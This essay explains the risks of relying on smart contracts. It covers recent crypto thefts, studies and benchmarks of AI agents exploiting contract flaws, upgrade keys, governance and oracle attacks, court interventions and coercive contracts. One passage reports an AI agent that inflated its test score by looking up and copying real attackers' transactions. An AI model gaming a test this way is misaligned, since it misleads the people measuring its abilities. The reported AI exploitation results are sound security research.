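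One theft in October 2026 was far larger than all of these. The National's *How a $6 billion hack became the world's biggest crypto theft* (2026) reports that the exchange Binance lost about $6.3 billion and that its partners helped freeze roughly $3 billion of it. Binance's preliminary finding is that the attacker got in through an engineer's laptop and submitted unauthorised withdrawals; no smart contract failed. Yet CertiK's *Security Dashboard* (2026) lists 97% of October's losses under "Exploit", evidently including Binance's, so a reader who took that label to mean faulty contracts would greatly overestimate the losses they caused.

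The dashboard's monthly figures add up to about $3.9 billion for 2025 and $6.1 billion for 2026 up to November 21, after subtracting money frozen or returned. Chainalysis, another tracing firm, puts 2025 at $3.4 billion. *Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026* (Frances, 2026) cites $2.72 billion for 2025 from the data site DefiLlama, and $8.74 billion for 2026 up to the end of October, before any recoveries.

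These shares describe the whole industry, where keys control much of the money. A simple escrow with no upgrade key has no master key to steal, so code flaws make up a much larger share of its risk than the industry-wide 11%.

Attackers took about $320 million from the reserve of Liquid Network, a separate blockchain on which traders move bitcoin quickly, in September 2026, according to CVJ.CH's *Liquid Network-Hack* (2026). Payments from the reserve needed 11 of 15 key holders, and nobody stole a key. A bug in the network's software let the attackers create tokens with no bitcoin behind them, and the key holders' systems paid out real bitcoin in exchange. A developer had written a fix on August 3, but, as at Parity, the fix for a known problem had not reached the software in use.

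### Searching for flaws with AI

BeInCrypto's *AI Pipelines Give Attackers Structural Advantage Over Crypto Defenders, Chainalysis Says* reports that, according to Chainalysis, an expert once needed days to take apart a single contract with unpublished source code, but attackers can now partly automate this work across a whole blockchain.

The most detailed test of how well AI agents can exploit smart contracts is a study for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Xiao, Killian and colleagues (2025) collected 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. For each one, they simulated the blockchain as it stood at the time and gave an agent the source code and an hour to write a profitable attack. With up to eight attempts per contract, ten models together succeeded on 207 contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated funds.

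The models may have read about many of those attacks in training, so Xiao and colleagues separately tested them on contracts that attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these contracts, or 56%, for up to $4.6 million. Because two contracts accounted for 92% of that value, the study's estimate that potential takings had doubled every 1.3 months over the past year is fragile. The success rate is more robust.

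They also ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Both agents found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. The GPT-5 run cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, so its profit would have been $218. An anonymous volunteer rescued the money that one flaw had put at risk. Four days after the agent found the other flaw, a real attacker found it too and took about $1,000. Xiao and colleagues expected costs to keep falling. Across four generations of Claude models, the amount of text a model had to process for a successful exploit had fallen by about 70%.

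EVMbench, which OpenAI released in February 2026 with the investment firm Paradigm and the audit firm OtterSec, tests AI agents on 120 flaws from 40 past audits. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports that the best agent at detection found 45.6% of the flaws, and the best at attack exploited 72% of a selected subset. Hints about where to look raised the success rate for attacks from 63% to 96%, and for repairs from 39% to 94%. EVMbench's designers concluded that finding a flaw is the hard part.

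Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They repeated the test with more combinations of model and software, and the best detection score was similar, at 47.5%. They then added 22 real attacks that took place after the release of every model they tested. The best agent identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases that the researchers could grade. But when five agents each had six hours per flaw to turn it into a profitable attack, all 110 attempts failed.

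That zero is hard to reconcile with the 56% in Anthropic's study. Anthropic's agents may have done better partly because they started with a million units of the blockchain's currency and could make eight attempts. Peng and colleagues gave their agents no hints, and the agents often failed to chain together the loans and transfers an attack needed. Two of the three researchers had ties to BlockSec, a security firm whose business benefits from their conclusion that human auditors remain necessary.

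*Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, a smaller test by the venture investor a16z crypto, shows how easily such scores can mislead. An agent running GPT 5.4 tried to reproduce 20 past price manipulations and succeeded in 10, but the researchers found that it had looked up the real attackers' later transactions and copied them. Once they cut off that access, it succeeded in 2. Giving it guidance drawn from those same 20 attacks raised the score to 14. In the failed cases the agent still identified the weakness, but it misjudged the profit or missed a step. It also gave up sooner when the researchers set a target of $10,000 instead of $100, so some failures came from bad estimates rather than a lack of skill.

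The models in these tests date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones have done more. Zcash is a cryptocurrency that can hide who pays whom and how much. *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026) describes a flaw in Orchard, Zcash's main system for private payments, that would have let an attacker create unlimited counterfeit coins undetected. The flaw had been live since May 2022, and years of expert review had missed it. Shielded Labs, a group that supports Zcash, had hired Hornby to look for such flaws. He found this one on May 29, 2026, a day after the release of Claude Opus 4.8, using that model and his own audit software. With the model's help he also wrote a working exploit, which he ran only on a private test network. Developers had closed the hole by June 2.

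Nobody can prove that the flaw went unused in the preceding four years, because Orchard hides the evidence. Wilcox and colleagues think earlier misuse is unlikely because so many experts had overlooked the error. CryptoSlate's *AI-assisted Zcash flaw exposes the supply integrity gap* notes that Zcash had not independently verified how much the AI contributed. CryptoSlate also reports that the security company Octane's AI found a bug that could have stopped about 38% of Ethereum's validators from producing blocks. Developers fixed that bug too, before anyone used it.

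A contract's author has to find every serious flaw, while a thief needs only one and can search again whenever a better model comes out. But the author can run the same models first, before the contract holds any funds, and knows what the code is supposed to do. The EVMbench hints suggest that such knowledge helps a great deal. Defenders therefore have their best chance when a contract is new, and attackers when it is old and nobody can repair it. CertiK found that a growing proportion of code exploits in early 2026 hit contracts more than a year old.

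The loss figures are inconclusive about whether defenders have the advantage. Losses from code flaws fell by almost half between the two periods in the table, but most of the earlier figure probably came from the theft of $223 million from the exchange Cetus in May 2025, which Frances lists. Without it, losses would have risen from about $60 million to $152 million. Bloomberg's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026) cites TRM's view that the hackers behind two larger thefts in April appear to have used AI to choose targets and design attacks. But TRM classes both thefts as infrastructure compromises, so they provide little evidence about the search for flaws in contracts.

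### What each check establishes

**Published source.** A blockchain stores a contract as compiled code that people can hardly read. Developers can publish the original source code, and a public website can confirm that it produces the stored program. Anyone relying on a contract should first check for this match, both for that contract and for every other contract it depends on. The match is often missing. Of about 39,000 recently traded tokens that Xiao and colleagues considered, about 23,500 had verified source code. Keeping the source secret gives little protection if attackers can automate reading the stored program, and it shuts out volunteers who might have reported a flaw.

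**Audit.** An auditor reads the code and reports any flaws they find. The report covers one version of the code, and the Parity case shows that it may be of little use after the code is reorganised. The code's author usually chooses and pays the auditor, so the other party should check which files the audit covered and whether the deployed code matches them.

An AI scan costs little to add, but a clean result is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Suppose a contract has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw, and a scan finds such a flaw 47.5% of the time, the best rate Peng and colleagues measured on the audit data. If the scan finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls only to about 5.5%. Peng and colleagues recommend such scans as a first pass before human review.

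**Formal verification** is a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification for every possible input, whereas a test tries only some inputs. Wilcox and colleagues say that Shielded Labs is attempting such a proof for Orchard, which they describe as a proof that no undiscovered bugs remain. That overstates what it can show, because a proof covers only the properties that somebody thought to write down. Suppose the specification for a Parity wallet had required only that no money leave without enough signatures. The frozen wallets would have met it, because no money could leave at all. The specification would also have needed to require that owners could always withdraw their money with enough signatures, and the proof would have needed to cover the shared contract.

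A useful specification for an escrow would state that the contract can always pay what it owes, that the deposit goes back only under the agreed conditions, and that every possible sequence of events ends in a payment to someone. Proving all this would still not show that the deposit was large enough or that the oracle would report correctly.

**Bug bounty.** A bounty is a reward for reporting a flaw instead of exploiting it, and its size must pass the same test as a deposit's. If a contract holds $1 million and the bounty is $50,000, a finder who cares only about money will steal if he expects to keep more than 5% of the million after laundering it and allowing for the risk of prison. TechRadar's *Liquid Network halts new transactions* reports that the people who took Liquid's bitcoin returned 3,400 of the 3,998 coins once the developers had fixed the bug. The 598 coins they did not return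 amount to a 15% bounty, worth about $47 million, which they set themselves.

**Small initial deposits.** The parties can start with small sums and raise them as the contract survives. This limits early losses, but a small deposit can secure only a small promise. A seller with ten crates to deliver can send them one at a time against a single deposit of 70, instead of locking 700 at once. Survival is also weak evidence of safety when the contract holds little money, because few thieves will have looked for flaws. A contract that survived with $500 in it may attract its first serious attack at $500,000. Xiao and colleagues found that the amount stolen in an exploit depended mainly on how much the contract held and had no meaningful link to the code's complexity.

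### Promises that last for years

Suppose that after all these checks a contract still has a 5% chance each year of failing through a fatal flaw. Its chance of surviving five years is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, and its chance of surviving ten is about 60%. Over the 20 days a crate takes to arrive, the chance of failure is only about 0.3%, which the traders can reasonably ignore. The real rate can't be calculated from loss reports, because they count only the contracts that failed. It may also change over time, since a new AI model can expose many old flaws at once.

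A long commitment therefore needs a larger margin. Suppose a seller guarantees a machine for five years. Building it properly costs her an extra 60, and the contract returns her deposit at the end only if the machine still works. If the contract were sure to survive, any deposit above 60 would be enough. With a 77% chance of survival, she gets the deposit back only 77% of the time even if she builds the machine properly, so the deposit has to exceed 60/0.77, or about 78. For a ten-year guarantee, it has to exceed 100. She also bears a 23% risk over five years of losing the deposit through no fault of her own, so she will probably want a higher price.

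A larger deposit helps here because she has to decide about quality at the start, before she knows whether the contract will fail. It does not help if she can wait to find out. Suppose she has instead promised not to supply the buyer's rival for five years, and would gain 60 by breaking that promise at any time. If a thief empties the contract in the third year, she can break the promise from then on without losing her deposit, however large it was, because it is already gone.

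She could reduce the risk by locking more than 60 in each of two contracts that different people wrote independently, though this would tie up twice the money. If the failures are independent, the chance that both contracts fail within five years is 0.23 times 0.23, or about 5%. A Parity customer who had spread his ether over ten of the affected wallets would not have had this protection, because he would have lost access to all ten on the same day.

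The parties could also renew the contract every year and move the deposit to newly checked code each time. This keeps the risk of failure in any one contract near 5%. However, if the seller can decline to renew, she has bound herself for only one year. If the contract instead obliges her to move the deposit, somebody must have the power to decide where it goes.

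## Finding who can still change the outcome

Anyone with the power to move a deposit to safer code could also move it back to the seller. A party should therefore find out who has such powers before relying on a contract. The contract itself may grant some of them. Others belong to people outside it: the company that issues the money, the operators of the blockchain, whoever supplies facts to the oracle, and judges. The party can inspect the contract's code first, then look at the powers these outsiders hold.

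### Upgrade keys

Code stored on Ethereum normally doesn't change, but an author can build a contract that takes its instructions from somewhere else.

1. A contract called a proxy holds the money at the address that users know. It has almost no rules of its own, only the address of a second contract.
2. When someone sends the proxy a transaction, it runs the second contract's code on its own funds and records.
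3. To change the rules, the holder of an upgrade key replaces the stored address with that of a new contract. The money stays where it is, and the next transaction runs the new code.

Parity's wallets borrowed shared code in much the same way, but their owners had no key with which to point them at a replacement.

Suppose the escrow for the crate is a proxy, and the seller's cousin holds the upgrade key. The seller keeps the crate, and the cousin installs a program that pays the seller the buyer's 100 and returns her deposit of 70. If the buyer had compared the proxy's published source with its stored code, the two would have matched, because the proxy's own code never changes. He also needed to check the second contract and find out who could replace it.

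Upgradeable proxies make up about 3% of the 44 million contracts that *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (2024) examined. That figure counts every contract equally, however much it holds, so it doesn't show how much money is in contracts that a key holder can change. Most upgradeable contracts have never been upgraded. *The Dark Side of Upgrades* (2025) found 830,387 upgradeable contracts on Ethereum and BSC, a rival network, and about 10% of them had ever changed. *Demystifying the Characteristics for Smart Contract Upgrades* (2024) put the share at only 1.8% of 32,186 Ethereum proxies, though it collected its contracts differently. Neither figure should reassure a buyer much, because someone who has never used an upgrade key can still use it once there is a deposit worth taking.

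Checking only for proxies misses other ways to change a contract. *Characterizing Ethereum Upgradable Smart Contracts and Their Security Implications* (2024) traced about 10,200 sequences of upgrades, and fewer than half used only a proxy. Nearly as many involved a fixed main contract that calls replaceable ones or keeps its data in a separate contract. In 110 cases, developers destroyed a contract and put different code at the same address, a method Ethereum has largely blocked since 2024. Automated searches also raise false alarms. *A Comprehensive Survey of Upgradeable Smart Contract Patterns* (2023) reports that its detection software was wrong about roughly 70% of the contracts it first flagged as upgradeable proxies.

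Once the inspector has found a key, the next step is to find out who holds it. *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (2025) treats control by a single account as a sign of bad governance when a contract has thousands of users. Requiring several signatures is safer, but only if the signers understand what they are signing.

Mondaq's *DeFi Exploits, On-chain Interventions, And The Private Key* describes how attackers robbed Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, on April 1, 2026. They first posed as a trading firm, met Drift's contributors at conferences and deposited more than $1 million of their own. The council that held Drift's administrative powers eventually gave them an open-ended authorization, signed in advance, which they used to list a worthless token as collateral at an inflated price, remove the withdrawal limits and take about $285 million in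 twelve minutes.

### Votes that change the code

Many projects let token holders or depositors vote on changes. Beanstalk, an Ethereum project whose token was meant to stay worth one dollar, had an emergency voting procedure. According to the security firm Halborn, a proposal could take effect after 24 hours if it had two thirds of the votes. In April 2022, an attacker used the procedure to empty the project of its funds.

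1. The attacker made a deposit, which gave the right to submit proposals, and submitted one that would transfer Beanstalk's funds to the attacker.
2. A day later, the attacker took out a flash loan, which Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* puts at over $1 billion, and deposited enough of it to control more than two thirds of the votes.
3. In the same transaction, the attacker passed the proposal, collected the funds and repaid the loan.

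Beanstalk lost about $182 million, and CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* puts the attacker's profit at $76 million. rekt.news' *Beanstalk* attributes the loss to flash loans and the absence of a delay, although there was a 24-hour delay that began when the proposal was submitted. The attacker had few votes at that point, and the rules required no wait between winning the vote and taking the money.

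A delay after the vote would have forced the attacker to repay the loan before the proposal took effect. If the contract had then counted the votes again, the proposal would have failed. Without a second count, the delay would at least have given depositors time to withdraw, or given a guardian, if the contract had one, time to cancel the proposal. The contract could also count only votes that people held before the proposal appeared.

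These remedies don't stop an attacker who can hold the votes for longer. At 10% a year, borrowing $1 billion for a week costs about $1.9 million, far less than $76 million. But no one lends $1 billion for a week without collateral, so the attacker would have to be very rich already and would risk losing money on the votes.

### Companies that issue the money

A deposit in ether can lose a fifth of its value before the seller ships. Traders can avoid this by using stablecoins, tokens that a company promises to redeem for a dollar each, but the company can then freeze the deposit. The token is itself a smart contract, and it lets the company block any address from sending it.

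After the theft from Binance in October 2026, Tether froze more than $1.5 billion of its stablecoin, USDT, within 30 minutes, according to The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack*. Tether says it has frozen more than 7 billion USDT in all and returned about 1.2 billion to victims and law enforcement by issuing new tokens. IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets* cites a TRM Labs estimate that the attacker still held about $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin, which have no issuer to freeze them.

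An issuer can freeze a contract's address as easily as a person's. In August 2022, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that mix users' cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, then froze about $75,000 of it inside those contracts, even though nobody could change the main contracts' code.

Freezes also have limits. Marino and Juels (2025) note in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* that stablecoins remain popular with money launderers despite these controls. The main danger for an escrow is that the deposit turns out to be stolen money. If the issuer freezes the deposit before the seller ships, it no longer binds her, just as if a thief had taken it from the escrow.

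### The network itself

The people who run a blockchain can override any contract on it if enough of them agree to change their software. The best-known case is The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract on Ethereum. In the spring of 2016, investors put in about 12 million ether, worth some $150 million and roughly 14% of all ether at the time. They were to vote on which projects to fund. Under the fund's terms, the code took precedence over any description of it in words. An investor who disagreed with the others could move their share of the money into a new fund, where it had to stay for about four weeks.

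On June 17, an attacker exploited the repeated-entry error in the split function to collect the same share again and again. About 3.6 million ether, worth roughly $50 million, went into a new fund that the attacker controlled. The compulsory wait gave everyone else time to respond. Volunteers used the same flaw to move most of the remaining ether out of the attacker's reach.

Ethereum's developers first proposed that miners, who produced blocks at the time, refuse any transaction that moved ether out of The DAO or its offshoots. Researchers found that an attacker could exploit this rule by flooding miners with transactions that took effort to check but paid no fee, and the developers dropped the plan. They then wrote new software that would move the ether in The DAO and its offshoots to a refund contract, where investors could exchange 100 DAO tokens for 1 ether. In an informal poll weighted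 by ether holdings, 87% of the vote was in favour, but the voters held only about 5% of all ether.

The change took effect on July 20, 33 days after the theft. Most miners installed the new software. A minority refused, arguing that a blockchain whose users could reverse a contract they disliked offered no more certainty than a bank. They kept running the old rules on a chain that became Ethereum Classic. Everyone who owned ether before the split now owned coins on both chains. The investors got their money back on Ethereum, but the attacker kept the stolen coins on Ethereum Classic, where they were worth much less. The smaller chain was also easier to attack. In 2019 and 2020, attackers gathered enough mining power to rewrite some of its recent blocks and spend the same coins twice.

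Ethereum's users have not repeated this kind of rescue, and they refused one to the owners of the frozen Parity wallets. A rescue would also be harder now because, if the chain split, a dollar in Circle's bank account could back a USDC token on only one of the two chains. Which chain people used would depend in large part on which one stablecoin issuers chose to support.

Smaller groups have since acted faster on other networks. In May 2025, after a thief stole $223 million from the exchange Cetus, validators on the Sui blockchain refused transactions from the thief's addresses. This trapped about $162 million, while the thief moved most of the rest to Ethereum. A week after the theft, validators with 90.9% of the voting power approved a software change that moved the trapped money, without the thief's signature, to a wallet controlled jointly by Cetus, the Sui Foundation and an audit firm.

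In April 2026, the Arbitrum Security Council took 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, from thieves without using their key. The ether was part of the proceeds of a $292 million theft from the project Kelp DAO. The thieves had moved it to Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and records the results there. The council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains that it temporarily upgraded the contract on Ethereum through which messages enter Arbitrum, so that the contract could send a transaction in the thieves' name. In a single transaction, the council upgraded the contract, moved the ether to an address from which only a further governance action could release it, and restored the old version. Nine of the council's 12 members voted in favour, according to Bitcoinist's *Arbitrum Acts Fast*, which also quotes critics asking how a network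 with such a council could call itself decentralised.

The council acted again after the Binance theft, freezing 8,426 ether and 74.6 million of Arbitrum's own tokens. By December, a vote on releasing them had received 160.6 million votes in favour, more than the 150 million needed for a quorum, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026).

A network is unlikely to change its software over a deposit of 70 for a crate. These cases matter more for large commitments, and for anyone who assumes that a contract is equally permanent on every blockchain. On Arbitrum, for example, nine people were enough to move money that its holder's key was supposed to control.

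### Oracles

Someone who can't change the code or move the money may still change the data the contract receives. Many contracts rely on a price feed, an oracle that collects prices from exchanges and publishes a combined figure. A manipulator can change that figure by moving the price on those exchanges for long enough.

Mango Markets was an exchange on Solana that let customers borrow against gains they had not yet cashed in. Its oracle took the price of Mango's own token, MNGO, from three exchanges where few people traded it. On October 11, 2022, a trader, Avraham Eisenberg, put about $5 million into each of two accounts. He used one account to sell futures, contracts whose value follows a token's price, to the other. They covered more than 480 million MNGO at about 4 cents each. He then spent several million dollars buying MNGO on the exchanges, and the price briefly reached 91 cents.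 The account that had bought the futures now showed a gain of over $400 million, and he borrowed nearly everything other customers had deposited. The price then collapsed, leaving almost nothing to back the loans. Fortune (2022) puts the loss at $114 million.

Mango's token holders also voted on how to spend its reserves, and Eisenberg had taken a large number of tokens. He offered to return part of the money if the holders would use the reserves to cover the bad debts and promise not to seek a criminal investigation. He voted for the proposal with more than 30 million tokens. It failed, but the holders approved a revised settlement under which he returned about $67 million and kept about $47 million.

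The settlement could not bind prosecutors, who had not agreed to it. In April 2024, a New York jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. In May 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian threw out all three verdicts. He vacated the two commodities convictions because New York was the wrong place to try a man who had traded from Puerto Rico. That ruling did not decide whether Eisenberg had committed those offences. The judge acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because prosecutors had not proved that he made a false statement to Mango, which had no terms of use forbidding what he did. Judge Clarke later used similar reasoning in the Peraire-Bueno brothers' case.

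A contract can resist this kind of manipulation by using an average price. Suppose someone pushes a token from 4 cents to 91 cents for ten minutes. The average over an hour would be 18.5 cents, and the average over a day only 4.6 cents. But a lender using the daily average would also react slowly to a real crash, and would keep lending against collateral that had lost its value.

If the fact is not a price, people may have to vote on it. Polymarket, a site for betting on events, uses an oracle that works this way. Anyone can propose an answer by posting a bond, and if others dispute it, holders of the UMA token vote on the answer. Those who vote with the majority earn a reward, and the rest lose a small part of their tokens. A voter therefore profits by predicting how the others will vote, whether or not the answer is true.

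In March 2025, people had bet about $7 million on Polymarket on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April. Token holders voted to settle the question as "yes", though the two governments did not sign a deal until April 30. One holder reportedly voted with about 5 million tokens from three accounts, around a quarter of the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its own guidance but refused refunds, saying that the market had not malfunctioned.

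The voting rules had worked as designed, so checking the code would not have protected the losing bettors. They needed to ask who held the tokens, and whether controlling the vote, by buying tokens or bribing their holders, would cost more than the bets were worth.

### Courts

A judge can give orders to people but not to a program. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, users of Tornado Cash challenged sanctions that covered contracts nobody controlled. The sanctions law let the Treasury block property in which a foreign person or entity had an interest. In November 2024, a federal appeals court held that Tornado Cash's unchangeable contracts were not property, because nobody could own them or keep anyone else from using them, and that the Treasury had therefore exceeded its powers. The ruling did not cover contracts that someone could still change, and it did not protect people from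 prosecution. In August 2025, a jury convicted Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business.

If someone does hold an upgrade key, any court with jurisdiction over that person can order them to use it. In February 2023, the High Court of England and Wales ordered the company behind Oasis, a service for managing cryptocurrency, to help recover assets that a thief had placed in contracts there. The company used its administrative keys and a weakness in their design to move the assets without the thief's consent.

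Arbitrum's freeze also brought in a court. Victims of terrorism claimed the frozen ether because they held $877 million in unpaid judgments against North Korea, which they blamed for the Kelp theft. COINTURK's *ABD mahkemesi, Arbitrum’daki 71 milyon dolarlık dondurulmuş ETH’nin Aave’ye aktarılmasına onay verdi* reports that Judge Margaret Garnett changed an earlier order restraining the transfer. The change let token holders vote to send the ether to a wallet controlled by Aave, a lender that the theft had left with bad debts. She preserved the victims' claims and protected anyone who voted or helped with the transfer from liability for breaching the restraint. After the Binance theft, a US court authorised the seizure or restraint of more than $1.2 billion, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Court Authorizes Seizure or Restraint of More Than $1.2 Billion* (2026).

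Raskin (2017), in *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts*, calls smart contracts strong or weak according to how much it costs to revoke or change them. Even when a contract is strong, a court can still change the outcome if it can identify the parties. DiMatteo and Poncibò, in *Quandary of Smart Contracts and Remedies*, conclude that contract law still applies, so a party can sue after the code has run. If the escrow wrongly pays the seller's deposit of 70 to the buyer, a judge can order the buyer to pay her 70 from his other assets. The order is worth little if he is anonymous or lives where no court will enforce it, because in practice only the code then binds him.

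### Leaving a way out

An escape hatch, a built-in way to stop or change a contract, weakens a commitment but can also rescue the parties from a mistake. Cohney and Hoffman (2020) describe Lockdrop, a contract to which investors had committed nearly $300 million by July 2019. Someone then found a flaw that could have locked up their money forever. Nobody had exploited it, but anyone writing a contract has to decide whether to rely on that kind of luck or include an escape hatch.

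A contract may be void in law while its code keeps making payments. To address this problem, Marino and Juels (2016), in *Setting Standards for Altering and Undoing Smart Contracts*, adapt three ways of undoing an ordinary contract: one party may end it under a right it reserved, all the parties may agree to end it, or a court may order it ended. In each case, the code should stop performing, respond only to those entitled to stop it, and pay for any work already done. If a party must pay a fee to leave, the code should collect it first.

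The parties can make a single term, such as the price, changeable by putting it in a separate "satellite" contract. One party proposes a replacement satellite, and the main contract switches to it only if the other approves, so the arrangement is an upgrade key that needs both parties' consent.

An escape hatch adds code, which can contain errors. In Marino and Juels' sample contract, anyone can call the function that names the parties and the court, the same mistake that destroyed Parity's shared contract. The court also can't end the contract until one party has proposed an amount for work already done and the other has approved it, so either party can block the court by doing nothing. Their simplest method for ending a contract relies on a command to delete it. Since 2024, that command has in most cases sent out the money but left the code in place. Their alternative, a switch that disables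 every other function, still works.

The more likely someone is to misuse an escape hatch, the more it weakens the commitment. A seller who gains 60 by keeping the crate would lose a deposit of 70. If she has a probability q of recovering the deposit through the hatch, her expected loss is 70(1 − q), which exceeds 60 only if q is below about 14%. A deposit of 100 would bind her as long as q is below 40%.

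A delay can reduce that probability to zero for a short commitment. If every change takes 30 days to take effect and the trade takes 20, no change announced after the trade begins can affect it. For a five-year guarantee, the same delay only gives warning. A depositor in a lending pool can respond by withdrawing, but the holder of a guarantee has nothing to withdraw, so the contract would have to let him object or claim compensation before the change takes effect.

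The delay also slows down repairs, and thieves can empty a faulty contract within minutes. Some projects therefore let a guardian pause a contract immediately but delay changes to its code. A pause can break a commitment that has a deadline. If the guardian pauses a hash-locked swap just before Bob uses the secret, Bob may miss his deadline unless the pause also stops the countdown.

An escape hatch that needs the consent of both buyer and seller works well if a forfeited deposit goes to the buyer. After a breach he is owed 70, so he won't release the seller for less. But if the contract would destroy the deposit, he loses nothing by releasing her, and she might buy his consent for 10. The seller in Schelling's example undid the buyer's bet this way. With such a hatch, Apple and Corning could likewise renegotiate a deal they had meant to lock in. Either party can also demand payment for agreeing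 to fix an honest error.

| | If the code has a serious error | If the seller cheats and wants her deposit of 70 back |
|---|---|---|
| No hatch | Nobody can repair it | She can't get it |
| Key holder can change the code after 30 days | Repair is possible if the money is still there | She can't get it during a 20-day trade, but might during a five-year guarantee |
| Buyer and seller must both consent | Repair is possible, but either can demand payment | She must pay the buyer about 70 if he would receive the deposit, or much less if the contract would destroy it |

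Giving the decision to outsiders avoids the bargaining but requires trust in them. Forkast reports a similar debate over a proposal for tokens whose transfers a panel could reverse. Supporters said anyone would be able to see the panel's power in the contract, while critics worried that its members might collude.

Someone making a threat has to choose an escape hatch even more carefully. Suppose the extortionist who locked 25 could recover it with his victim's consent. If the victim refused to pay, both would want to use the hatch, because it would save the victim 80 and the extortionist the 20 that the attack would cost him. A victim who finds such a clause can therefore refuse to pay, and so can one who finds that the extortionist alone holds the upgrade key.

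## Contracts built to coerce or bribe

A coercive contract is a smart contract that commits its author to punish or bribe others so that they act against their interests. In the simplest kind, an extortionist puts up a deposit that he loses if a victim refuses to pay and he doesn't attack. He will carry out the threat if the deposit is large enough and the contract gives him no way out. Researchers have described subtler contracts, including one that offers a bribe that costs the briber nothing if it works. Criminals on blockchains have mostly preferred to steal, so the theory is well ahead of practice.

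### Ten coins and the order of commitments

A proposer makes one offer to split ten coins with a responder. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. The responder will turn down 0 but would rather have 1 coin than none, so without contracts the proposer offers 1 and keeps 9.

In Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach's game-tree model, the responder can do better by removing some of his own moves. If he deploys a contract that makes him reject any offer below 9, the proposer can either offer 9 and keep 1 or offer less and keep nothing, so she offers 9.

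She can prevent this by committing before he does. Her contract offers him 0 coins if he has committed and 1 coin if he has not, so he stays uncommitted and accepts the 1 coin.

| Who commits | Offer | Proposer gets | Responder gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Responder, to reject less than 9 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Proposer first, to offer 0 to a responder who commits | 1 | 9 | 1 |

With one contract, the result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 modelled a dominant firm that fixes its plans before its rival does. The player who visibly commits first is the leader, and the others have to respond to that commitment. With two contracts, the first can depend on the second, and the result is a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader announces how she will respond to each action the follower might take.

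In the coin game, the proposer doesn't need such a rule. Committing to offer 1 whatever happens would serve her equally well, and she would not have to detect the responder's contract. A rule becomes useful when the leader wants the follower to do something he would never choose otherwise. To enforce the rule, her contract has to recognise his. No general method can work out what an arbitrary program will do, but she can avoid this problem by demanding that he deploy one exact program and punishing him if he deploys anything else.

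Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach note that committing first is never a disadvantage in their model, since a player can always deploy an empty contract. In the coin game, each player gets 9 coins by committing first and 1 by committing second. Each would therefore pay up to 8 coins to have their contract recorded first, and the block producer who decides the order could collect most of that. If both commit without seeing the other's contract, one may be bound to offer 1 coin and the other to reject that offer, and they lose all ten coins.

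*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) illustrates the advantage of going first with the British "letters of last resort". Each new prime minister writes secret orders telling submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. Suppose an enemy can read the letters and has already ordered its own submarines to strike if the letters call for retaliation. The prime minister then has to choose between provoking an attack and leaving the country defenceless.

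It's hard to predict how people will play once contracts can depend on one another. A player with 30 decisions between two options can leave each decision open or remove either option, which allows about 200 trillion combinations. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach found a fast method for games with two contracts in which everyone can see every move. Its running time is proportional to the number of positions times the number of possible outcomes. They conjecture that the problem is NP-complete with three contracts, which would put it among problems for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. They prove that with an unlimited number of contracts, it is at least as hard as any problem in a class that probably includes problems harder than the NP-complete ones.

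These are worst-case results, so a particular small game may still be easy to solve. They matter most to a designer who wants to rule out every possible threat against a contract with many users. An attacker needs only one threat that works and doesn't have to solve the whole game. The analysis also assumes that everyone knows what each outcome is worth to everyone else. In practice, a threatener is probably more likely to misjudge those values than to miscalculate.

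### Games that commitments leave unchanged

Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same when the players can make such commitments, in any order. They tested two of the escrows described earlier and found that Schwartzbach's wager before a fallible arbiter is resilient, but Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari's escrow for digital files is not.

Suppose a file sells for 100 and is worth 150 to the buyer, and each side locks a deposit of 40. In an honest trade the buyer gains 50. But the seller can commit to sending the wrong file unless the buyer first commits to complaining about the right one. If the buyer obeys, he gets the file but loses his deposit for making a false complaint, so he gains only 10. He still obeys, because if he refused he would get the wrong file, complain and recover his money, for a gain of 0.

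The seller gains nothing from this, because she receives 100 either way, but Landis and Schwartzbach assume that players choose the outcome that hurts others when their own payoffs are equal. With a deposit above 50, the buyer would refuse. Landis and Schwartzbach say that the seller can still coerce him at any deposit by threatening to send garbage, in which case the contract would destroy his money if he complained. But if he can accept the garbage and lose only the price, that threat also fails once his deposit exceeds 150.

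The same attack doesn't work on Schwartzbach's escrow. The arbiter sometimes rules wrongly, so a false complaint would cost an honest seller money on average, and she has no reason to force the buyer to make one.

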